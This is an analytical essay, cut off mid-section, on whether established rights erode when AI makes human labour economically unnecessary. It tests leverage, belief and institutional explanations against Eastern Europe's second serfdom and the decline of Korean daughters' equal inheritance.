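# Can established human rights erode once their economic foundations disappear?

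## What rights depend on, and how to tell when they erode

A right is a claim that other people or the state have a duty to respect. Many rights, including the right to vote, spread while rulers and employers needed ordinary people's work, taxes and military service. Artificial intelligence may end much of that need, and it is unclear whether existing rights would survive without it.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working once that need goes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which machines do every economically valuable task better than people do, without human help. Labour's share of income would then fall steeply,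 and inequality would rise by default, because people cannot accumulate labour as they can capital, and a small group owns most of the capital. Two hypotheses extend the worry from income to power. The first, gradual disempowerment, is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). The second, the intelligence curse, is that income from AI, like income from oil, removes the reason for those in power to invest in ordinary people. Both concern the future, so most of the evidence has to come from earlier changes in how much those in power needed ordinary people.

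### Kinds of rights

A written right exists in law, whether or not anyone enforces it. An enforced right is one that its holder can make others respect in practice. A column in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian gives an example. With millions of people out of work, an employer can tell a worker who objects to bad conditions that hundreds of others would take the job. The worker can no longer use the law, even though it hasn't changed. *Mind the Gap*, by Voigt, calls this distance between text and practice the de jure/de facto gap. Voigt thinks it is huge in many countries and notes that economists who study constitutions have paid little attention to what makes governments comply.

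Erosion is harder to detect when officials stop honouring a right than when the right is repealed, because the law does not change and there is no dated document to find. The evidence is instead in what people with the right could actually do, such as whether workers who complained kept their jobs or whether voters who turned up could cast a ballot.

Rights also differ in what they protect. A freedom from coercion is a right not to be forced or held, such as an employee's right to quit. A claim on resources is a right to land, income or support, such as a state pension. A political right is a right to take part in government, above all the vote and the citizenship it depends on.

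Different kinds of rights burden the powerful in different ways. An employee's freedom to quit can deprive an employer of scarce labour, while a pension takes money from the treasury every month. Voters can use the ballot to ask for more of either. So there is no reason to expect all rights to weaken together when labour loses value, and some are already better upheld than others. Linos's *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis* cites earlier work by the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg, which found that governments, on average, uphold social and economic rights less often than civil and political ones. That work covers a period when governments still needed workers.

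The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, assigns its rights to everyone, simply as human beings. Older rights usually belonged to people of a particular rank or place. Magna Carta (1215) secured entitlements of England's feudal lords, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 secured what its drafters regarded as the ancient rights of Englishmen. A medieval peasant's right to leave a lord's estate was one of these older rights, and it depended on what local law or custom allowed peasants of that status. When serfdom later tied peasants in Eastern Europe to their lords' estates, nobody had to reject a principle about all humanity.

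Medieval and early modern cases still show a good deal about how people lose rights. Someone had to find removing the right worthwhile, overcome whoever enforced it, and make the change last, and the same would be true today. These cases show much less about how far the modern belief in universal rights protects people, because so few rulers then held it. A series of losses from those periods may therefore make present-day rights look more fragile than they are.

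### Three explanations of why rights last

In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asked why powerful people ever obey constitutional rules that conflict with their interests. James Madison, one of the designers of the US Constitution, had feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" that a determined majority could ignore. Something other than the text has to make powerful people comply, and the three main candidates are leverage, belief, and the difficulty of changing established institutions.

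Leverage is what people can withhold or threaten, such as work, taxes, military service, votes or public order. On this view, rights last because removing them would provoke a response too damaging for the powerful to risk. The essay *Automation and political power* argues that a state physically depends on its population's cooperation, and that the system can break down if enough people refuse to follow orders.

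Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviewed the historical research on how the vote spread and found several kinds of leverage behind it. Rulers needed willing recruits for mass armies, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. They also needed taxes to pay for those wars, and taxpayers asked for the vote in return. Industrial employers came to depend on educated workers. The review found less support for the threat of armed revolt, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic.

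All of this concerns how people won the vote, but they may keep it for different reasons. Von Knebel gives other reasons why democracies have survived: they have tended to grow richer, win their wars and make better use of information. According to one estimate in the review, income per head rises by about 20 percent after democratisation. A ruler who wants a rich and secure country would then have a motive to respect political rights even if nobody was threatening to strike. Von Knebel expects automation to weaken these advantages too, and thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear.

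People can also be useful without having leverage. A slave owner may depend entirely on slaves' work, but the slaves have little leverage as long as the owner can stop them from withholding it. Where labour is scarce and valuable, employers have reason both to compete for workers and to coerce them, so high demand for labour protects workers' rights only if they can refuse to work.

A second view is that rights last because people believe in them. Chafetz, replying to Levinson, argued that an account based on interests leaves out political morality, and that people may obey a constitution because they feel morally obliged to follow the community's decisions. Linos describes how such a belief could form over two generations. The first generation of leaders talks about human rights because polite international society expects it, and the next grows up hearing that language everywhere and comes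 to mean it. Linos offers this as an alternative theory and does not test it, but if it is correct, even a right that a government adopted for show could gain real support.

Leicht's *AI & Jobs*, an essay on full automation, concedes some evidence for the view that rights rest on belief. Societies have long devoted a growing share of their resources to welfare and charity, and they continued to do so after armies became smaller and more technical, which should have reduced the threat ordinary people pose. A pure leverage theory has trouble explaining this. But Leicht suggests that the generosity may depend on shared circumstances, since most people today work, face similar risks and can picture themselves in a claimant's position. If a few people own everything and the rest have no work, that sympathy may fade. In that case belief also depends on the economy, though it responds more slowly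 than leverage does.

Laws, courts and habits can also make a right hard to remove, whatever people think of its holders. Courts cannot do this alone. As Levinson points out, people with money and guns still have to decide to obey a judge, and they do so when the alternative is worse. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect to win a later one and because fighting over it could mean civil war. Parties and pressure groups spend years learning to work within the existing rules, and much of that effort would be wasted if the rules changed. Some laws gain defenders among the people they benefit, as Social Security, the American public pension system, did. Over time, people also get used to an arrangement and find it hard to imagine another.

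According to Levinson, the right to vote is also protected because people who have it will not vote to give it up, and neither will the politicians who rely on their support. This does not protect it against someone who takes it away by undemocratic means.

*Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* summarises a book in which Chilton and Versteeg compared countries with and without particular constitutional rights, and countries before and after adopting them. Constitutional rights to free speech, freedom from torture, freedom of movement, education and health care were not associated with better practice, but the rights to form unions, form political parties and practise a religion were. Chilton and Versteeg argue that this is because people generally exercise these last three rights through organisations. A union or a church can persuade its members that the government has crossed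 a line, and can assure a nervous protester that others will turn up too. But they liken constitutional rights to speed bumps, which can slow a government down but can't stop one that is set on repression.

Part of the protection that institutions give to rights depends on their members' economic leverage. A union's main source of power is the strike, which is not much of a threat when nobody needs the strikers' work. Churches and political parties are less vulnerable, although they too need members with money. Automation would probably weaken some institutional defences much faster than others.

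### What each explanation predicts when work loses value

If leverage sustains rights, they should weaken soon after people's work loses its value, and weaken most for those who have nothing else to withhold. Claims on resources look the most vulnerable, because they would still cost money but secure nothing in return. Political rights would also come under pressure, since Von Knebel argues that as inequality grows, elites have more to lose from redistribution and hence from democracy. Freedom from forced labour might become safer, since nobody gains by holding a worker whose work is worthless. Freedom from arrest could weaken, though, because AI may also make it cheaper to surveil people and suppress revolts. A lost right should return only once people found a new form of leverage.

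If belief sustains rights, the value of work should matter much less. Rights should hold for as long as enough people think the holders are entitled to them, and greater wealth should make them easier to honour. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are optimistic in roughly this way, though about living standards rather than rights. They expect full automation to push wages down, potentially below what a person needs to survive, but still to leave most people vastly better off, because wages are only one source of income. Leicht objects that living can remain expensive even when goods are cheap. For example, a coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would cost very little today, but nobody sells it. The belief explanation also implies that opinion shifts before rights fail, for instance through a campaign to present the holders as undeserving or as outsiders.

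If institutions sustain rights, those rights should survive the loss of leverage for a while and then decay, with the best-organised holders keeping theirs longest. Leicht makes a similar forecast and adds that the damage would be hard to undo, because rebuilding an institution takes the leverage that people would by then have lost. Leicht cites as evidence the American cuts to foreign aid, in which a very rich country withdrew fairly small sums from people who had no means of pressing for them. But aid recipients abroad had no vote in the United States and no legal right to the money, so the cuts are weak evidence of what would happen to citizens who have both.

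These predictions are hard to tell apart over short periods. A pension that survives for ten years after pensioners lose their influence counts against a strict leverage theory, but it fits theories based on belief or institutions equally well. The order of events and how a right is removed are often more informative than whether it survived.

### Comparing the historical cases

People have lost established rights in very different settings, from the estates of early modern Eastern Europe to present-day Kuwait. Four questions make the cases comparable:

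1. What had sustained the right? The answer may be scarce labour, military service, a court that peasants could reach, a shared belief, or several of these together.
2. What changed? If the holders' work lost its value only after they had lost the right, that cannot have been the cause. A war or a change of regime in the same years makes any economic explanation less certain.
3. Who removed the right, and by what steps? A parliament may repeal it openly, or officials may stop enforcing it, attach new conditions, or let private violence do the job.
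4. Did it come back? If so, it matters whether the holders regained leverage, opinion changed, or an outside power forced the issue.

Even careful answers about a set of reversals cannot show how often people lose rights, because the set includes only cases that ended in loss. For example, von Knebel cites a finding that only about a fifth of the democracies that had begun to slide towards autocracy avoided a final breakdown. On its own, this makes democracy seem almost hopeless, because it leaves out every democracy that never began to slide.

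Studying only cases where rights were reversed can also suggest a false cause. Suppose that in every known reversal, the people who lost their rights had recently seen their work lose its value. If just as many groups kept their rights after their work lost its value, the reversals would seem to support the leverage explanation only because those other groups were left out. The comparison therefore needs to include cases where rights persisted, and one clear case is enough to refute the claim that rights always fall when leverage does.

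Adding such cases still does not yield a rate, because they are also hand-picked. They are harder to find, too, since a lost right leaves behind petitions and lawsuits, while a right that continues gives people little reason to write anything down. Modern political rights are also difficult to study because democracy is young. The samples are small, as von Knebel acknowledges, and many other things were changing at the same time.

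## The second serfdom: how Eastern Europe's peasants lost the right to leave

In the mid-15th century many peasants in Eastern Europe could leave a lord's estate once they had paid what they owed. By the mid-17th century most had lost this right and become serfs, who were bound by law to an estate or a lord and owed that lord work or payments. In Western Europe serfdom had been common in the Middle Ages but had declined in most regions by 1500. Historians call its growth in the East, mainly from the 15th to the 17th century, the second serfdom.

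The right to leave was a freedom from coercion that also gave peasants leverage, because a lord who demanded too much could lose his workers. Once they could no longer leave, he could raise their labour dues, the unpaid work they owed him, which contracts usually stated in days per week.

### How the law changed

Russian peasants lost the right to leave gradually. Under the law code of 1497, they could change lords once a year, in the week before or after St George's Day in late November, if they had met their obligations and paid a leaving fee. The code of 1550 kept the same dates but raised the fee and added another charge.

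The government then began to declare "forbidden years", in which peasants could not move even around St George's Day. Many accounts date the first to 1581, when Ivan IV suspended the right as a temporary measure after years of war, Tatar raids and crop failures. Milestone Documents' *Great Muscovite Law Code* dates it to 1570 in parts of Novgorod province. By the 1580s forbidden years were normal, and the government announced occasional free years instead, the last in 1602.

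Peasants could still run away. A decree of 1597 gave lords five years to reclaim them, so anyone who stayed hidden for longer was safe. Smaller landowners petitioned for decades to extend the limit, and in 1642 the government raised it to ten years. After riots in Moscow in 1648, the government conceded and abolished the limit in the code of 1649. A law of 1658 made flight a crime. By 1678 about four-fifths of Russian peasants were serfs.

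The Statutes of Piotrków restricted Polish peasants' movement in 1496, and by the mid-16th century none could leave without the lord's explicit permission. From 1521 they could also no longer complain to the royal court, which removed an outside check on what a lord could demand. Early in Polish serfdom, a peasant might have worked for the lord for less than three weeks a year. One or two days a week became common in the 16th century. In extreme cases in the 18th century, a family owed eight days of labor a week for a standard holding, so one member worked for the lord full-time and the others sometimes had to help.

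In Estonia, peasants lost their rights in practice long before they lost them in law. German and Danish crusaders conquered the country in the early 13th century, and *Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) describes the terms on which Estonians submitted. By contract they kept the right to move, to own land and to leave it to their children. In return, each household owed taxes, a tithe and about two days' work a week. During the 14th and 15th centuries, Estonians lost the rights to move and to own land, and their labour dues rose. The Baltic German lords set the dues and judged cases in the local courts, so peasants had little chance of enforcing the old terms. Serfdom was nearly complete in the 16th century, but the law did not confirm it until the 17th.

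### Why scarce workers tempted lords to bind them

These changes happened in countries with a lot of land and few people to work it. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar argued that the two were connected. His model starts from a country where anyone can have good land and farming takes little equipment. Peasants there can keep everything they grow on their own farms, so they will not work for somebody else for less, and a landowner who pays them that much has nothing left over. Such a country has mostly family farms, as the American North did, and very few people can live off rent.

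Now suppose the government gives a small class the sole right to own land. Peasants have to work for one of these owners, but they can still choose which. Since land remains plentiful, each extra worker adds almost as much to the harvest as the one before. The owners therefore bid against each other until wages come close to the full value of what a worker produces, which leaves the owners very little. To live off the peasants, they need the government to also forbid peasants to leave. The bidding then stops, and each owner can take most of what a peasant family produces beyond what it needs to survive.

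Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two of them can. A country with free land has family farms if its peasants are free, and serfs or slaves if it has landowners who do not work. Where land is scarce, free peasants will pay to use it, so landowners can live off rent. The key factor is the land-labour ratio, the amount of usable land per worker.

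The idea came from the case of Russia. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden in about half the years between 1492 and 1595, and with the Crimean Tatars almost constantly. Taxes could not support a large enough army, so Moscow assigned land to soldiers and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But from 1552 Russian conquests opened up better soil along the Volga, and many peasants moved there to escape taxes, raids and Ivan IV's persecutions. Land was now even more plentiful, and the old centre was even shorter of workers.

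For a while, great landowners supported the peasants' right to move because it brought them workers. They could offer privileges and protection that soldiers with small estates could not match, so the soldiers opposed free movement. Ivan IV and the upheavals of 1598 to 1613 then weakened the great landowners. In 1610 and 1611, while negotiating to put a Polish prince on the Russian throne, leaders of the gentry asked for a treaty clause forbidding peasants to move.

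The treasury also wanted people to stay put, since migration disrupted tax collection. Many peasants wanted the same, because a village was jointly liable for its taxes, and when a family left, its neighbours had to pay its share until the next census. Peasants were therefore not united in defending their right to leave.

The Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky, whose work Domar drew on, thought peasants had been unable to leave mainly because they owed their lords debts they could not repay. Domar found this puzzling, because a government has no need to forbid people to leave if their debts already prevent it. The explanation based on scarce labor also fits some later habits. Russia replaced its basic land tax with a household tax and then a head tax, and well into the 19th century novelists described a landowner's standing by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned the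 size of his estate.

Domar admitted that the model does not explain why a government sides with landowners. Without such a government, free land produces free farmers. Serfdom can also outlast free land or even begin after it has gone, as happened in Russian-ruled Ukraine in the 18th century. Many Polish peasants moved to open land in Ukraine, which would have made workers scarce in Poland, but Kliuchevsky thought they moved because serfdom was already getting worse. Domar could not tell whether the migration or the worsening serfdom came first, and suspected that each had reinforced the other.

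### When a lord would free a serf

Free workers were supposed to produce more than serfs, because they had more reason to work well. They also cost more, because an employer has to pay them a wage, while a serf costs only subsistence. On Domar's account, a lord who cares about profit will free a serf only if the extra output exceeds the extra pay:

P(free) − P(serf) > W(free) − W(serf)

Here P is what each kind of worker produces and W is what each costs. Suppose a free worker produces 12, a serf produces 9 and subsistence costs 5. The result then depends on the wage free workers can get.

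| | Serf | Free worker at a wage of 10 | Free worker at a wage of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Cost to the lord | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Left for the lord | 4 | 2 | 6 |

At a wage of 10, freeing the serf brings in 3 more but costs 5 more, so the lord keeps the serf. At a wage of 6, it costs only 1 more, so the lord frees him. The free worker is equally productive at either wage, so the country would produce more with free labour in both cases, but the lord gains from it only when the wage is below 8.

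Domar thought that population growth would eventually make free labour cheap, as long as technology and capital did not change. As the land fills up, each extra worker adds less to the harvest and wages fall towards subsistence. A free worker then costs little more than a serf and is less trouble to manage. Landowners can also live off rent, because people now compete for land. Owning people becomes pointless, and the serfs, in Domar's words, "become free provided they stay poor".

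Freedom and prosperity can therefore move in opposite directions. Population growth makes peasants poorer but gives lords less reason to restrict them. A fall in population makes peasants better off, provided nobody responds by taking away their freedom. Technical progress has no predictable effect, because it can raise both the advantage of free labour and the wage free workers can demand. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, greatly increased the profits from American slavery. Lords may also keep serfs after serfdom stops being profitable, for prestige or because they find serfs more reliable than hired workers.

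### Why the plague did not bind peasants in the West

The Black Death reached Western Europe in the late 1340s and killed so many people that land became plentiful there too. Domar's reasoning suggests that lords would then have bound the survivors to the land, but serfdom went on declining. Domar conceded that his hypothesis was of little value here. He guessed that English landowners could not unite behind a ban on movement because the plague had probably hit some estates harder than others, and the lords who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract their neighbours' workers. The laws that Richard II's government did pass were half-hearted and ineffective. Domar also wondered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400.

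In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner argued that labour scarcity could explain neither why serfdom weakened in some countries nor why it intensified in others, because labour had become scarce across the whole continent (summarised in Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, *Was Domar Right?*, 2021). He thought the outcome depended on the struggle between lords and peasants.

Other historians had argued that a shortage of workers could free people. According to M. M. Postan, English peasants who survived the plague gained because they could take over empty farms or find work in towns. Marian Małowist made a similar point about Eastern Europe in the 13th and 14th centuries, when landlords in thinly settled regions made concessions to peasants. So Eastern peasants may have owed some of their early freedoms to the same shortage that later gave lords a reason to take those freedoms away.

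Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, showed how a scarcity of workers could either increase or reduce coercion. In their model, an employer can spend money on force to make it harder for a worker to refuse the job. When workers become scarce, the price of what the employer sells rises, so extra effort from each worker is worth more and force becomes more profitable. But scarcity also improves workers' outside options, the best alternatives they have to their present employer, which makes force less worthwhile. Coercion increases only if the price effect is larger than the outside-option effect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that if employers have to pay for the means of coercion before they know whether they will find any workers, scarcity gives them another reason to spend less on it.

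On this account, Western peasants kept their freedom because they could go to large and fairly free towns, while Eastern towns were few and small. The same plague could therefore have had opposite results in the two regions.

This is only a partial answer to Brenner, because outside options depend on who has power. Russian peasants could flee to new lands on the Volga and the southern frontier until the gentry persuaded the government to let lords reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. In Estonia, the Baltic Germans controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways, whose language made them easy to recognise. Eastern peasants had nowhere to go partly because lords had blocked their escape, and the model does not explain why English lords failed to do the same.

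### What 11,000 Bohemian villages show

Comparisons between countries cannot easily settle the argument, because the countries also differed in their laws, rulers and towns. In an earlier version of *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) therefore compared villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, where the same laws let all lords demand forced labour. They used a 1757 tax register that listed the labour dues, land and households of 11,349 villages. The average village had 13 or 14 households, which together owed the lord 27 days of human labour a week. About 16 percent of villages owed none, though their residents still faced restrictions on moving.

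Villages with more land per household owed more work. *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2018) finds that in the three-quarters of villages with less than 12 hectares per household, a 10 percent increase in land per household went with about 2 to 3.4 percent more human labour. Many serfs also had to bring draft animals, and when Klein and Ogilvie included the animals' work, the effect was about three times as large. They suggest this was because a lord could notice a missing ox more easily than a missing person, and because animals were less useful than people in town trades.

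The effect faded where land was most abundant. Klein and Ogilvie think that serfs in those villages needed nearly all their time to survive, so lords could take little more from them. After the Thirty Years War ended in 1648, lords temporarily excused people in badly depopulated villages from labour dues. Very severe labour shortages could apparently lead lords to make concessions even to people who had no right to leave.

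Something else, such as the kind of work a lord needed, might have affected both the dues and the amount of land. To reduce this problem, Klein and colleagues matched 5,199 of the villages to a register from 1654. They used land per household in 1654 to predict land per household in 1757, then measured how dues varied with the prediction. For most villages, the estimated effect was larger than in the earlier analysis. The method works only if no unmeasured influence on the dues of 1757 already existed before 1654. Soil quality could be such an influence, since it changes slowly and their data do not include it.

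Villages near larger towns generally did not owe less work, although they should have if outside options protected serfs. In the clearest association, villages with better access to full-sized towns on other lords' estates owed more. Towns gave landlords somewhere to sell what their serfs produced, and townspeople used their legal privileges to restrict rural crafts that competed with their own.

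Bohemia had hardly any large towns, so that finding does not show that towns could never protect serfs. Prague had about 60,000 people, and the next largest town had 7,000 or 8,000. According to Klein and Ogilvie, 7 percent of people in European societies with serfdom lived in towns of over 5,000 in 1750, against 17 to 19 percent in societies without it. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, but serfdom may also have kept towns small by stopping people from moving to them. In 2017, Klein and Ogilvie treated the weakness of Bohemian towns as support for the model. In the 2021 version, Klein and colleagues were more cautious and left the effect of towns to further research.

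### What three plagues did in Estonia

Sweden ruled Estonia in the 17th century and required registers of what each serf household owed, which were binding on both lords and serfs. Raster collected thousands of these entries and compared the same manors before and after plagues in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12.

The last plague, which arrived with a war, killed an estimated 57 percent of the population. On some manors it killed nobody, and on others it killed every serf. Raster found that soil, roads, population density, earlier labour dues and other local conditions did not predict which manors in a county suffered most. This makes the deaths close to a natural experiment in labour scarcity.

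Raster measured labor dues in days a week per Haken, a unit of about 6 hectares. By 1732 the average was 27.5 days, so a household with half a Haken, the typical holding, owed nearly 14 days a week and had to send at least two workers. Raster's estimates imply that a manor whose population had halved demanded about 4 more days per Haken than one in the same parish whose population had stayed the same. When Raster used only the losses that recorded plague deaths could account for, the figure rose to about 9 days. This second estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 day to about 18.

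Raster finds the same pattern after the two earlier plagues, but the evidence there is much weaker. No count of plague deaths exists for them, so Raster used the change in each manor's population, which also reflects births, war and flight. On average, manor populations had even grown between the counts Raster compared. If heavy dues drove serfs to run away, the same pattern would appear even if losing people did not lead manors to raise dues. The effects are also tiny. A manor whose population had halved demanded less than half an extra day per Haken after the plague of 1657, and less than a tenth of an extra day after the plague of 1605–6.

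Raster also reports that scarcity increased coercion more where serfs had fewer outside options. This would be the most direct support for Acemoglu and Wolitzky, but the main text gives no estimate of how much difference those options made.

Both studies cover people who were already serfs. They suggest that lords who had the power to coerce used it more when workers were scarce, which supports part of Domar's argument. But they cannot show that scarcity caused peasants to lose the right to leave. In Estonia, peasants had lost that right well before any of the three plagues.

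### Grain exports and noble power

Export demand, as well as scarcity, made forced labour profitable. Polish nobles sold grain to Western Europe through the Baltic ports and built up large estates where serfs grew it. As the trade expanded, nobles replaced money rents with labour dues. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, foreign demand raised the price of grain and therefore the value to lords of an extra day's work.

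Exports alone cannot explain the second serfdom. Grain was already an important Estonian export when peasants there could still move and owed only about two days of labor a week. Bohemian lords put serfs to work in breweries, mines, glassworks and fish farms as well as in the fields. In Russia, the government was mainly concerned with supporting an army.

In all these countries, lords could get the state to act for them, or at least keep it out of their way. Lords have difficulty tying peasants down alone because, although they all gain if nobody takes in runaways, each gains even more by quietly taking in someone else's. Klein and colleagues describe how Bohemia's rulers solved this problem by requiring landlords to return one another's serfs. The Bohemian nobility had won a civil war in the 1430s, and between 1450 and 1500 the crown and parliament passed laws that let lords restrict movement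 and demand more labour. Polish nobles also extended their privileges around this time, notably in a constitutional law of 1505.

In Estonia, a ruler's disapproval of serfdom achieved little against local lords. The Swedish crown found serfdom distasteful because it did not exist in Sweden, and made plans to abolish it. The crown took over many of the Baltic Germans' manors, but Baltic Germans still ran a lot of them, and the serfs' conditions did not improve. Russia then conquered Estonia in 1710 and gave the manors back. The Swedish crown had opposed serfdom for decades, but it needed the cooperation of those who profited from it.

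Brenner was right that labor scarcity alone does not decide the outcome. In England, lords kept competing for workers because they were divided and the government's measures to stop them were weak. In the East, lords could stop competing because the state or their own courts enforced the ban.

### Did the ban on leaving work?

Some historians, including Markus Cerman, think Eastern peasants were less unfree than the legal texts suggest. Schlager Group's *Great Muscovite Law Code* gives the more traditional view that the code of 1649 finished reducing once-free Russian peasants to a condition often compared to slavery. Stanziani thinks serfdom was more like a racket than like slavery. He argues that many peasants still moved about Russia, and that until the first half of the 17th century people assumed the restrictions were temporary. By the 1630s landlords could, for a fee, give peasants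 written permission to marry on another estate or move to a town.

There is other evidence that law and practice differed. Domar noted that large gaps between the two were quite possible in Poland-Lithuania. Raster found signs that Estonian serfs moved after plagues even though they needed their lord's consent. Some serfs in Bohemia also left illegally.

But people who have to buy permission to leave no longer have a right to leave. In Bohemia, Klein and colleagues report, lords and village communities mostly let people go if their departure would not reduce the supply of forced labour, for example because they had little land or had found a replacement. People who left without permission risked fines, prison, the loss of their property and punishment of their relatives. Serfs paid substantial fees for permits, which they would probably not have done if they could have left safely without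 one. Serfdom let lords charge peasants for something they had once been entitled to do, and it held the workers lords most wanted to keep, even if the revisionist historians are probably right that it did not hold everyone.

### Freedom without land

Peasants regained the right to leave only centuries later. Serfdom formally ended in Bohemia in 1781, in Prussia in 1807 and in most of Russia in 1861. Estonian peasants were the first in the Russian Empire to be freed, in 1816 in the province of Estonia and in 1819 in Livonia, which included what is now southern Estonia.

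Unusually, landowners led the abolition there, through the Baltic Germans' own parliament. Young scholars from Germany had brought Enlightenment ideas and worked among Estonians as pastors, and some lords had come to see serfdom differently. Raster doubts that altruism explains the decision, because serf revolts preceded the reforms and most people agreed that farming needed to change. The landowners gave up rather little. Former serfs could move within the country if they registered with the police, and could buy land, though few had the money. The lords kept their estates and evicted many peasants. They could still demand labour dues as rent, until the authorities outlawed these in Livonia in 1849 and in Estonia in 1856. Living standards fell in the decades after abolition.

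This is close to what Domar expected when labour becomes cheaper. Estonia's population had recovered from the last plague by 1772, so workers were probably less scarce in 1816 than a century earlier, and lords could free their serfs and still profit from the land. Raster does not test this explanation, and the revolts may have mattered more. The right to move still benefited those who used it, as former serfs who changed manors between 1836 and 1851 went, on average, to ones that demanded 2.3 fewer days of labour a week per Haken.

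Eastern Europe's peasants lost the right to leave because labour was scarce and they had nowhere to go, so their case is not a direct precedent for an economy in which human labour is worthless. Suppose that in the earlier example neither a serf nor a free worker could produce even the 5 needed to feed one. A lord would then want them off the estate, much as Highland landlords later expelled the tenants they had first held on to. The closest parallel in this history is Estonia's abolition of serfdom, after which many peasants who had just gained the freedom to leave were forced to do so.

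## How Korean daughters lost their equal share of inheritance

Korean daughters lost their right to an equal inheritance mostly in the 17th century. Their own fathers and brothers stopped honouring it, although the law still granted it. An inheritance is a claim on resources, so whatever a daughter received left less for her brothers. Eastern Europe's lords, by contrast, needed laws, courts and one another's cooperation to take away peasants' right to leave.

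Daughters lost their equal share of inheritance under the Chosŏn dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910. Its founders followed Neo-Confucianism, a school of Chinese thought whose leading philosopher was Zhu Xi (1130–1200). His handbook *Family Rituals* set out a model of the family in which descent passed only through men and the eldest son led ancestor worship.

### Equal shares under the code of 1485

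Under the Koryŏ dynasty (918–1392), Koreans traced descent through both parents, and brothers and sisters inherited equally. *The Impact of Confucianism on the Korean Kinship System* (Deuchler, 2021) describes how a newly married couple usually lived with the wife's parents. The wife owned her own property, and she could leave her husband because her family would take her back. People were scarcer than land, and a large household could farm more of it. Families therefore tried to keep as many members as possible, and equal shares gave brothers and sisters a reason to stay.

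The Neo-Confucian reformers wanted to change this, but the officials whose families they hoped to reform did not cooperate. The dynasty's legal code, the Kyŏngguk taejŏn, completed in 1485, was a compromise. It made the eldest son the preferred heir to the ancestral rites but confirmed that sons and daughters inherited equally. According to Marie Seong-Hak Kim's *Rites and Rights*, the only difference was an extra fifth for the child who performed the rites.

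Slaves and land were the two main kinds of property. Suppose a couple with two sons and two daughters left 42 slaves. The elder son, who performs the rites, counts for 1.2 shares, and the other three children count for 1 each, which makes 4.2 shares in total. Each share is 10 slaves, so the elder son receives 12 and his brother and sisters receive 10 each.

Only legitimate children inherited equally. *The Lines of Power*, a 2025 chapter on slavery in Korea, gives the usual share as one-seventh for the child of a free concubine and one-tenth for the child of a slave concubine. The government had openly created much of this inequality. A 1413 law forced men with several wives to rank them, and the children of the lower-ranked wives lost status and property.

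Surviving documents suggest that families took the rule about legitimate children seriously. Google Arts & Culture describes the division of a married woman's estate in the 16th century. Lady Kim left 58 slaves, two tile-roofed houses, and large areas of rice paddy and other farmland. Under the document's preface, the estate was to be divided equally, except that the eldest son, An Sun, should have more for the ancestral rites. One daughter had died, so An Sun shared the estate with his remaining sister. He received 33 of the slaves, which left at most 25 for her. The code's extra fifth would have given him about 32 slaves.

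Even some slaves divided property in this way. In 1540 a 76-year-old slave named Pongman owned farmland in six places and had two daughters, who belonged to two other masters. Pongman's own master treated him as childless, which would have let the master claim everything when Pongman died, so Pongman drew up a contract. *The Lines of Power* calculates that it gave the master almost 7 percent of the land and the daughters 46 and 47 percent. Pongman had too little power to rely on custom alone, so he gave his master some of the land to protect his daughters' inheritance of the rest.

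### How daughters' shares shrank

In 1972 the sociologist Choi Jae-seok published a study of more than 80 documents in which families recorded how they divided an estate. Choi (2005) summarises the results in *A Criticism of M. Deuchler's The Confucian Transformation of Korea*. Until the mid-1600s, sons and daughters inherited equally and took turns performing the ancestral rites. Eldest sons gradually took over the rites during the rest of the century, and from the early 1700s usually performed them alone.

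Inheritance came to depend on who performed the ancestral rites. After the mid-17th century, families increasingly cut daughters' shares and enlarged the family head's. Kim reports that from the 18th century at the latest, the son who took over the rites tended to receive the whole estate. However, a 1910 Japanese survey of Korean customs found that younger brothers still received part of the estate.

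Families changed at different speeds. In 1632 one landowner divided all his land and slaves almost equally among his sons and daughters, regardless of where the fields were. He split the six children of one slave woman among three heirs. Google Arts & Culture describes a 1680 division in which the eldest daughter was still an heir, but the family had put the property reserved for ancestral rites into the first son's share.

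Genealogies also changed. According to Boram Kim (2023), early Chosŏn genealogies listed sons and daughters in order of birth. The Yu family of Munhwa's 1562 genealogy recorded daughters' descendants as fully as sons' and filled ten volumes. The 1689 edition filled only five. Choi thinks the family began to discriminate against descendants through daughters between these two editions.

Historians roughly agree on the timing. Deuchler describes a change that took more than a century and thinks descent through men had taken root in ritual by 1600, a little earlier than Choi's documents suggest. Mark Peterson's case studies also place the change mostly in the 17th century, according to London Korean Links' page on *Korean Adoption and Inheritance*. But Choi accuses Deuchler of borrowing Choi's earlier findings without credit. If that is true, Deuchler's agreement with Choi is not independent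 confirmation.

Much less evidence also survives from before the change than from after it. Kang (姜), in *栗谷先生 男妹 分財 記考*, a study from the 1960s, counted only about 500 inheritance papers among the 5,200 property documents in Seoul National University's library. Most came from the 18th century, and papers from before the Japanese invasion of 1592 were extremely rare. One of these early papers records how the Neo-Confucian philosopher Yulgok and his brothers and sisters divided their inheritance.

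### A law that nobody repealed

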